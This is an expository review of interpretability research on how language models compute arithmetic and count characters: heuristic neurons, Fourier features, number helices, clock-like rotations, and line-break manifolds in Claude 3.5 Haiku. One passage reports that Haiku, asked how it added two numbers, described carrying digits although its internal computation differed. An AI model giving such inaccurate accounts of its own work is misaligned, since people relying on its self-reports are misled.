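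The estimate also assumes that the labels can replace the neurons and that the unlabelled 9% don't matter. Nikankin and colleagues examined some of these 288 or so neurons and found no pattern, but they note that the neurons may still belong to the bag of heuristics under rules that people haven't recognised. If they can only be described by copying out their weights, they add more than 50 million bits. The total length of the description therefore depends much more on the unlabelled neurons than on the rules.

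### Lists that follow from a short rule

A long list can have a short description if a simple procedure generates it. For example, the modulo rules for results use 11 divisors and 83 remainders. Labeling all 83 separately takes about 1,000 bits, but a loop that runs through the divisors and remainders takes one line. Whether a bag of heuristics counts as an algorithm depends partly on whether such a loop exists.

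The clearest case is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million weights, trained on random games of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) counts 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal and finds 610 neurons that detect groups of them almost perfectly. Neurons in just three layers, each serving a single square, together cover 75% of the arrangements.

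Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers lowers the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affects other moves. In the last layer, removal raises the probability by 15 points. These late neurons seem to reduce the probability of legal moves, perhaps because all legal moves were equally likely to be chosen in the training games. The network also works out who owns each piece using rules that are often wrong individually, and later layers correct the errors. The best guess in the study is that the network learned only a collection of independent rules, though it remains possible that it also learned a single succinct algorithm.

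The 1,036 arrangements have a short description, because a loop over the 64 squares, the 8 directions and the possible lengths of the trapped line produces exactly that number. The legality neurons look like a bag of heuristics when listed individually, but their checks together resemble a short program. A reader of the study commented that an ordinary program that tests for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and that nobody looking at those checks would see the loop if a machine made them all at once. In the theory of circuits, a family of parallel circuits counts as an algorithm if one finite procedure can generate the circuit for every input size.

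Other comments suggest that the network could hardly have done otherwise. It has only 8 layers and cannot feed a finished result back into an earlier layer, so it cannot find the state of the board in the obvious way, by replaying up to 60 moves in order. It has to do much of the work in parallel. A transformer that completes "226 − 68 =" with a single token has the same restriction.

In Othello, the rules of the game generate the list, but nothing comparable explains why a language model has its particular arithmetic rules. The Othello example therefore doesn't show that the arithmetic rules follow from a short loop. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders after division by 11, 13 and 15 but none for 12 or 14. A loop would have to account for these gaps and also produce the rules' strengths, on which the model's errors depend.

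### Whether the labels fit the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues say that researchers tend to impose human abstractions on models, and that their own rule types share this limitation because they defined the types by hand. Some of their examples suggest that the types divide up the neurons' behaviour awkwardly. One addition neuron in the last layer mostly raises answers that end in 63 or 64, such as 164, 163, 464 and 363. Its labels are "the tens digit is 6" and "the result ends in 64". On a circle that repeats every 100, a single short arc covers all these answers, so one rule about angles can replace two approximate rules about digits and intervals. Heuristic neurons in general may arise because the model stores numbers as Fourier features or helices.

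The labels also change with the format of the problem. Naganna and colleagues took the neurons shared by all three formats (symbols, code and word problems) and labelled them separately in each. On average over the four operations, only 31% of these neurons got exactly the same set of rule types in all three, though the sets overlapped a good deal. Addition was the most consistent, at 54%. A neuron that implemented one rule should keep its label whether the problem appears as an equation or as code. Many neurons probably respond in a graded way that comes close to several rules, so a small change moves them across the threshold of 0.6.

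In their counts for addition written in symbols, nearly four in five labels concern the result, and the rest concern the operands. The most common labels are for the result's digit pattern (808 neurons), remainder (596) and range (387). Many late neurons therefore respond to properties of an answer that the network has already partly worked out. The labels don't explain how the network got those properties from the operands, which is where one would expect to find an algorithm if there is one.

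### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a network can spread one property over many neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million features and traced how the features influence one another on a given prompt.

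Researchers found two parallel paths for "36+59=". One handles the approximate size of the numbers. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

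Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table features". The model needs these intermediate steps because no feature can detect a total of, say, 15 directly from the two numbers. A feature fires when its total input passes a threshold. If one part of that input depends only on the first number and the other part only on the second, a feature that fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, because together those two sums contain the same four inputs. The rules about particular combinations of digits therefore result partly from the network's components, as did the long list of neurons in the modular-addition networks.

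The two paths suggest a program much shorter than 3,200 labels: estimate the sum, look up its last digit, and take the nearest number to the estimate that ends in that digit. The program never has to carry, and its answer is always right if the estimate is within 4 of the true sum. If the estimate is off by 6 or more, the answer is usually wrong by a multiple of ten. GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly ten would fit this program, though GPT-J is a different model and its errors may have another cause. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether such a program reproduces Haiku's answers. The program also leaves out how Haiku estimates the sum, which could take up most of a full description.

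Haiku also reuses the lookup features in other tasks, which is some evidence that they are primitives. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when Haiku predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it predicts the year of a journal citation. The citation is to volume 36 of *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model in effect adds 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

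Asking the model for its method doesn't reveal any of this. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to do addition separately.

The evidence from Haiku has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and uses its attention patterns without explaining them. Their experiments confirm that particular features matter but do not show how much of the calculation the two paths account for.

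### Models that work digit by digit

The school method depends on separating a number into digits, but Llama 3 processes 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues therefore warn that models that process one digit at a time might work differently, and studies of small networks suggest that they can. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition handles the digit positions in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions. They also identified a rare kind of sum on which it does badly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add and say they completely verified its algorithm, including the edge cases. These studies show what a transformer can learn, but the networks were trained specifically on addition, so the results are weak evidence of how language models do arithmetic.

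There is also some evidence that language models do arithmetic digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and confirms by intervention that each circuit affects its own digit. If that is correct, many of the pattern rules that Nikankin and colleagues list may be parts of a column-by-column method, which sorting neurons by rule type would have hidden. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided between algorithmic and heuristic accounts, and tries to connect the two by following addition through Llama-3-8B layer by layer.

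*The Shape of Addition* (2026) disputes an assumption in many of these accounts that the model's internal values are discrete. It treats the carry as a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise, to get a digit. True-or-false rules can only approximate such a quantity, and a closer approximation needs more rules.

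## Geometric studies of arithmetic in language models

Several studies describe a number inside a language model by its position on a circle or a helix, rather than by whether it fits a heuristic neuron's rule. These descriptions can use basic operations such as "rotate by an angle", and a few periodic functions could replace many separate rules.

### Fourier features in GPT-2

A Fourier feature represents a number by the sine and cosine of an angle that repeats with a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 108 all have the same angle. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such features in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They had first fine-tuned it on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, after which it solved 99.7% of new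 problems correctly.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP raise the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, while most MLPs raise those of numbers close to the correct answer, 108. The researchers call a component's effect approximation when it raises the logits of numbers of about the right size, and classification when it raises those of all numbers that have the same remainder as the answer when divided by a given number, such as 2.

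A Fourier transform rewrites a pattern of logits as a sum of waves. In this example, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to make 108 the top answer. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is 0.007% lower at 107, so it gives only the approximate size of the answer. A wave with a period of 2 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 300, but it is at its lowest at 107 and 109.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing some of them from the outputs of attention, the MLPs or both. They counted periods up to about 10 as short.

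| Waves removed | Accuracy, removed from attention | Accuracy, removed from MLPs | Accuracy, removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the short waves from attention made the answers wrong by less than 6. So in this model the MLPs mostly estimate the size of the answer, and attention mostly determines the last digit. The MLPs must also contribute to the last digit, because removing the short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

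The Fourier features came from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition problems from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy but had no Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained from random weights, but 100% when they gave it the number vectors from the text-trained version and kept those vectors fixed.

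The extra training might have created a method that ordinary models lack, so the researchers also examined GPT-J and Phi-2, a 2023 model with 2.7 billion weights, using four worked examples in the prompt instead of extra training. They found similar waves, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, but the researchers couldn't inspect those models' internal values. The errors alone are weak evidence that those two models use the same method, because a mishandled carry also gives an error of 10 or 100.

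### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the three mid-sized models from 2021 to 2024 without training them further. In GPT-J, they found that the residual stream for the numbers 0 to 99 varies along a roughly straight line as well as in waves. They combined the two in one formula:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

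Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$, and the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list $B(a)$ has nine entries, and the matrix $C$ maps each entry to its own direction in the stream. For $a = 37$, the linear entry is 37, and the angles for the four periods are 180°, 144°, 252° and about 133°. This generalised helix combines one line with four circles, whereas an ordinary helix has only one circle.

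To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the stream to its top 100 principal components, the directions in which its values vary most, and then found $C$ by linear regression. They chose the periods partly by judgment. A Fourier transform showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the wave with period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

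Activation patching gives better evidence that the model uses this structure. The researchers ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number, inserted the fitted value for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also inserted the real values, the nine largest principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. The table shows the largest effect at any layer for each of six tasks.

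| Task | Real values | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real values, compared with 73% for the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Helices fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole stream at that position.

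The straight line contributes little to these results. Removing it lowers the effect on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, probably because every operand is below 100 and so already has its own place on the circle with period 100.

The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. On division it does no better than the polynomial, so the waves seem to add nothing there. To solve the equation, the model only has to repeat $a$, yet the helix recovers two thirds of the effect of the real values. The model's representation of a number therefore contains information that the nine entries leave out. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the straight line has a sharp break at 100.

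### The claim that language models use the Clock

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, all three models add with a version of the modular-addition networks' Clock algorithm, which combines the angles for $a$ and $b$ into the angle for $a + b$. The researchers worked out the details in GPT-J, where attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these helices into a helix for $a + b$, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

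The main evidence is that a helix for $a + b$ fits the residual stream at the last position. In patching tests at some layers, the helix's nine entries preserve more of the model's behaviour than 27 principal components do. This baseline is weaker than it looks, because principal components capture whatever varies most, including things that don't affect the answer. Still, it is impressive that a formula with nine entries chosen in advance can beat it.

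The components mostly fit the proposed roles. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these carry the helices for $a$ and $b$, five send the helix for $a + b$ to the output, and four do some of both. Eleven MLPs account for 95% of the effect of patching all 28. The MLPs influence the answer much more than attention does, whereas in GPT-2-XL attention contributed much to computing the last digit. The models differ in design, and only GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition, so either difference might explain the contrast.

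The researchers also fitted a formula to each of the 4,587 neurons that matter most for addition. It gives the neuron's input, before the nonlinear function:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\ b,\ a+b\}} \left[c_t\, t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

The numbers $c$ set the strength of each term, and the numbers $d$ set where each wave peaks. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' inputs with the formulas' values and set all other neurons to their averages, the model was roughly 75% as accurate as with the real inputs. The model answered about 80% of prompts correctly with the real inputs, so it should answer about 60% correctly with the formulas.

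The formulas do not describe the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$. They predict a neuron's input, which then passes through GPT-J's own nonlinear function and output weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm but could not isolate that computation. The Pizza algorithm and numerical integration both produce the same angle without those identities.

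A model that looked up every sum in a table would also have a helix for $a + b$ if it represented the answer the way it represents other numbers. GPT-J probably doesn't use such a table, because the inputs to the neurons in layers 14 to 18 vary periodically with $a$ and with $b$. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-J combines angles for the operands into angles for the sum, but it doesn't show that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm to do so.

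The last stage is also only partly explained. The late neurons raise and lower the logits periodically, but in patterns too complicated for simple trigonometric functions to describe.

The case is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. In a summary of the work, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix for $a + b$ "a considerably worse fit" in this model, and think language models probably combine several algorithms. They suggest that the difference comes from Llama's gated MLPs. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, which makes other methods possible. They also note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B behave differently from those in GPT-J.

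Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a straight line would be enough for addition, without the circles that GPT-J uses. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, added numbers by adding their positions on the line, and took the number nearest the result. The line fits the representations very closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer. The researchers conjecture that the circles protect against such errors.

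### How waves could produce heuristics

A neuron that follows a wave could look like a heuristic neuron if it fires only when the wave is high. The examples below were invented for this report to illustrate the idea and don't describe measured neurons.

Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(t-8)/10)$, where $t$ is the sum. The input is 1 when $t$ ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and at most 0.31 otherwise. If the neuron fires only above 0.9, it follows the rule "the result ends in 8". With a threshold of 0.5, it follows the rule "the result ends in 7, 8 or 9". A small change in the threshold or the cosine's amplitude can therefore change the neuron's label, which might explain the label changes that Naganna and colleagues found.

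A range rule can come from a wave with a period of 100. If the wave peaks at 165, it has a height of 0.59 at 150 and 180, and 0.54 at 149 and 181. A neuron with a threshold of 0.55 fires when the sum lies between 150 and 180, but also when it lies between 50 and 80, because 65 and 165 have the same angle. Something else has to separate the two ranges:

- **The straight line.** If the input also includes $t/100$ and the threshold rises to 2.08, the neuron fires from 150 to 186 and no longer fires near 65. The range is a little lopsided because larger sums get a larger boost.
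- **A longer wave.** A second wave with a period of 200 that also peaks at 165 is at its lowest at 65. With a threshold of 1.45 on the total, the neuron fires from 150 to 180 and nowhere else below 200.
- **Another neuron.** The neuron could keep firing in both ranges while a different one lowers the logits of answers below 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a period of 200 is common in the late neurons' effects on the logits, and suggested that it distinguishes answers below 100 from those above. Their finding makes the longer wave plausible but doesn't show that any range neuron works this way.

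A neuron can also combine waves into a narrower rule. If it adds a wave of period 10 to one of period 100, and both peak at 64, its input is 2 at 64 and about 1.81 at 54, 63, 65 and 74. With a threshold of 1.9, it fires only on sums that end in 64. The range, pattern and modulo rules that Nikankin and colleagues list could therefore all come from the same few waves.

The rules for remainders after division by 11 or 13 don't fit this account, because the helix has no waves with those periods. Neurons labeled with these rules may use information outside the helix. Some might match their labels only loosely, since a score of 0.6 was enough to assign a label.

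### The length of the helix description

The formula for one neuron contains 27 fitted numbers: a linear strength and four waves with two numbers each, for each of $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. For 4,587 neurons, that makes about 124,000 numbers. Four of the 27 are redundant. The linear term for $a + b$ repeats those for $a$ and $b$, and on whole numbers a wave with period 2 needs only one number instead of two. Without the redundant numbers, about 106,000 remain. (The counts and lengths here are this text's own arithmetic.)

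| Description | Size |
|---|---|
| Input weights of the 4,587 neurons | 18.8 million numbers, or 300 million bits |
| Fitted formulas for the same neurons | 124,000 numbers, or 2 million bits |
| Table of all sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | 76,000 bits |
| Column addition with a table of digit sums | 425 bits and a few instructions |

The formulas take up about 150 times less space than the weights they replace, but they are 26 times as long as a table of every answer. Even if their numbers were stored at 4 bits each instead of 16, they would still be several times longer than the table. Their length also excludes the neurons' output weights, another 18.8 million numbers.

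A much shorter program describes the main quantities. It represents $a$ and $b$ as angles with four periods, adds the angles, and finds the answer that best matches. But this program doesn't predict what any particular neuron does, and GPT-J's errors depend on details that it leaves out. Yip and colleagues closed most of a similar gap in the modular-addition networks with a single integral. If GPT-J's fitted numbers followed a comparable pattern, a short program could generate them, but no one has yet found such a pattern.

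### When Fourier structure is not used

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the researchers who led the GPT-2 study, showed that waves in a model's number vectors are weak evidence that the model uses those waves. It found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model examined, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

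A better test is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the remainder from a model's internal values. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same text and scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. For the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, the transformer's probe scored 85. The probe for an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored about 0, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

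Suppose a network represents each two-digit number by the sum of its digits. On average, this sum is one higher for numbers ending in 8 than for those ending in 7, so its Fourier transform has a clear peak at period 10. But 29, 38 and 47 all have the sum 11, so no probe can recover their last digits. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, such a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

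They also changed the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When they kept each run of numbers intact but moved it into another passage, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. The surrounding words and the other numbers nearby evidently both help the model learn a number's remainders.

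Fu and colleagues warn against inferring a method from Fourier peaks alone, and give their own earlier study as an example. This objection applies less to the filtering experiments on GPT-2 and the patching experiments on GPT-J, because they changed the waves and measured the effect on the answers.

The structure that supports these probes appears in many language models. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect in models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. In the researchers' own models, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 performed near chance. This makes it harder to explain the neurons labelled with remainders after division by 11 or 13, unless later layers compute those remainders.

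The periods depend on how people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained networks only to add six-digit numbers in base 15, the probes worked for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, those probes stayed at chance. How the text is split into tokens also matters. When nine-digit numbers were split into three tokens each, every token of the answer was a sum that wrapped around at 1,000, and the networks learned usable waves. When sums were below 1,000, each number was a single token, nothing wrapped around, and the waves varied with the random starting weights.

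*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. Probes built from sine waves could usually read a number in ordinary text with more than 80% accuracy, and a probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the others. The researchers also report that strengthening the wave structure can reduce arithmetic errors.

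Reuse on this scale is a good reason to include Fourier features in a set of primitives. But Štefánik and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. A helix fitted to prompts of the form "a+b=" may therefore describe numbers less accurately in other contexts.

### When the sum appears

*Addition in Four Movements* reports four overlapping stages of addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 32 layers. Probes can first identify the kind of sum in the prompt, such as $a + b$ or $a + a$. They begin to detect carries and the sum in the middle layers, reaching nearly 100% accuracy by about layer 19. They identify the sum's separate digits best after about layer 28. The right answer first becomes the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

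This evidence is compatible with both the algorithmic and the heuristic account. Decoding a carry with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the carry. The probes for the sum chose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, so they only had to identify the last digit. It is therefore also less clear that the whole sum can be decoded before its digits. The probe results do suggest which layers to examine, and a later study of a closely related model found the operands being combined in layer 18.

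### Addition of hours, days and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months on a circle, and the obvious short program would instead turn that circle by half a revolution.

The researchers located this step with distributed alignment search, a form of patching that searches for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity. If the search succeeds, copying only the activations along those directions from another prompt changes the answer as predicted. At the last position, the researchers could change the starting month more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and they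 could change the resulting month instead. The same happened with hours and days. The circle of months didn't appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the sum.

Feucht and colleagues then copied values between different tasks. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across the three calendar and clock tasks, such copying gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, copying from that question into an addition prompt gave the right sum 63% of the time, so many of the errors arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

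The extra 100 would be expected if the model represents these small sums mainly by waves with periods of up to 100, because 14 and 114 then have the same angles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for hours, days or months.

On these tasks, layer 18 relies mainly on 28 of its 14,336 neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's neurons fire with that period and write to a circle of the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the group with period 10 add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22.

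These neurons are the best evidence so far that the heuristic and geometric accounts can describe the same mechanism. In the question about hours, one neuron multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would probably label this neuron with modulo rules, but its output is also one part of a rotation on the circle with period 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between two signals in this way on the clock and calendar tasks. The Clock's identities also require multiplying a signal from one input by a signal from the other, so gated MLPs might make a Clock easier to build. Kantamneni and Tegmark left the periods of 20 and 50 out of their helix, which may be one reason it fitted Llama poorly.

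The 28 neurons do not explain everything the model does on these tasks. The researchers left the other layers intact and did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. When they tried to set the sum directly by changing the waves, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal. Deleting the layer's other neurons mostly harmed additions of two large numbers, so some neurons with long periods are probably missing from the list. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards.

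If each neuron could be fully described by a period, two input phases, an output phase and a strength, the 28 neurons would take roughly 2,200 bits to describe, including the bits needed to identify them (this is also a rough estimate made for this text). That is about a thousandth of the length of the formulas for GPT-J, though it covers only one layer. The same description would work for numbers, hours, days and months. Feucht and colleagues tested the layer with the real neurons in place, so it is unknown how much accuracy would remain if such formulas replaced them.

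## How a language model counts characters on a curved manifold

Angles and rotations also help to describe how a language model decides where to end a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 2024 model in which Lindsey and colleagues had traced two paths for addition. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the newlines go. A short program for the task has three steps:

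1. Count the characters since the last newline.
2. Subtract the count from the line width.
3. Start a new line if the next word needs more characters than remain.

In the study's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42, leaving eight. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the right prediction is a newline. If the next word were "tin", it would need only five, and the line could continue.

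The task is harder for a language model than the program suggests, because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number, with no information about how many characters it contains, and the text never states the line width. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku still predicted the newlines reliably at every width.

### Ten features and one curve

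Gurnee and colleagues first examined Haiku using a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that track the number of characters since the last newline. Each is active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 for one and roughly 45 to 65 for another, and the ranges widen as the counts increase. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely than either could alone.

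Because each feature fades out as the next one fades in, the researchers suspected the ten features were approximating something continuous. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for every count from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, which looks like a helix in the first three. This kind of curve, along which a quantity varies continuously, is a feature manifold. When the researchers rebuilt the stream from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

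Fitting a linear formula would not have revealed the curve, because such a formula can also read a position from a curve that moves steadily in one direction while it twists in others. A linear formula predicts the count from the stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though Haiku stores the count along a curve.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If the model stored the character count and the line width each as a distance along a single direction, each vector would have one entry, and the head could only multiply the two numbers. That product doesn't determine how many characters remain on the line. A count of 48 on a 50-character line and a count of 30 on an 80-character line both give 2,400, although two characters remain on the first line and 50 on the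 second.

A straight line also has poor resolution. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to distinguish 41 from 42, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Gurnee and colleagues note that transformers handle such large differences in length badly, partly because they rescale the residual stream before each layer.

At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This would take up 150 dimensions of a stream that also has to carry the model's other information about the text. It would also make comparisons fragile, because 48 would be as different from 49 as from 140. Probes that read the count after layer 1 are typically off by about five characters, and with separate directions, an error of even one character would result in no match.

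A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. Gurnee and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the counts lie on a closed loop of $n$ positions. With six dimensions, it can take the form

$$v(c) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{n},\ \cos\tfrac{4\pi c}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{4\pi c}{n},\ \cos\tfrac{6\pi c}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{6\pi c}{n}\right)$$

where each pair of entries can also have its own strength. If the line width $w$ has a vector of the same form, comparing the two gives

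$$v(c)\cdot v(w) = \cos\tfrac{2\pi (w-c)}{n} + \cos\tfrac{4\pi (w-c)}{n} + \cos\tfrac{6\pi (w-c)}{n}$$

which depends only on the number of characters remaining, $w - c$. The table shows the result for $n = 180$, divided by its maximum. (The numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements of Haiku.)

| Characters remaining | One circle (2 dimensions) | Three circles (6 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
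| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| 64 | −0.62 | 0.02 |

Even one circle separates the two lines that multiplication did not, with scores of 1.00 and −0.17. As in the modular-addition networks, the extra circles help separate nearby values. They also make the score rise again at larger differences, from −0.44 to 0.02. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call ringing, when they compared Haiku's vectors for different counts.

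Ringing doesn't by itself show that a network uses Fourier features. In a simulation, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions each attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest, and they formed a rippled curve with the same pattern. But on most curves of this kind, no linear operation moves every point a fixed distance along the curve. Rotating each circle by the right angle does this on the Fourier curve, and Haiku's curve allows something similar. Fourier components also describe Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. They lose some accuracy because they don't allow for the wider spacing of features at high counts.

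### How attention heads compare the count with the width

Newline tokens have their own features for the width of the line they end, and these widths also lie on a curve. To compute the remaining space, the model has to compare the width stored at an earlier newline with the count at the current token. Attention heads can do this because a head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by transforming the vectors at both tokens and comparing the results.

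Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If a head's offset is 5, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50 and a count of 75 with a width of 80. The head then attends strongly to the earlier newline when about five characters remain, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer didn't align the curves this way.

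One boundary head is not enough, because its output can be similar at different distances from the end of the line, as the first head's is with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head moves the stream along nearly a single direction, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others, since one head could not produce enough curvature. This is a point in favour of the geometric description, because a list of active features would not have led to the prediction so directly.

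### The decision to start a new line

About 90% of the way through its layers, Haiku has an estimate of the characters remaining and a representation of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream for each number of characters remaining and each length of next token, from 1 to 15, and found that the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. In a simplified picture, a point's horizontal position is the number of characters remaining and its vertical position is the length of the next token. The token is too long at every point above a diagonal and fits at every point on or below it. A single plane in the network's space can therefore separate the two cases.

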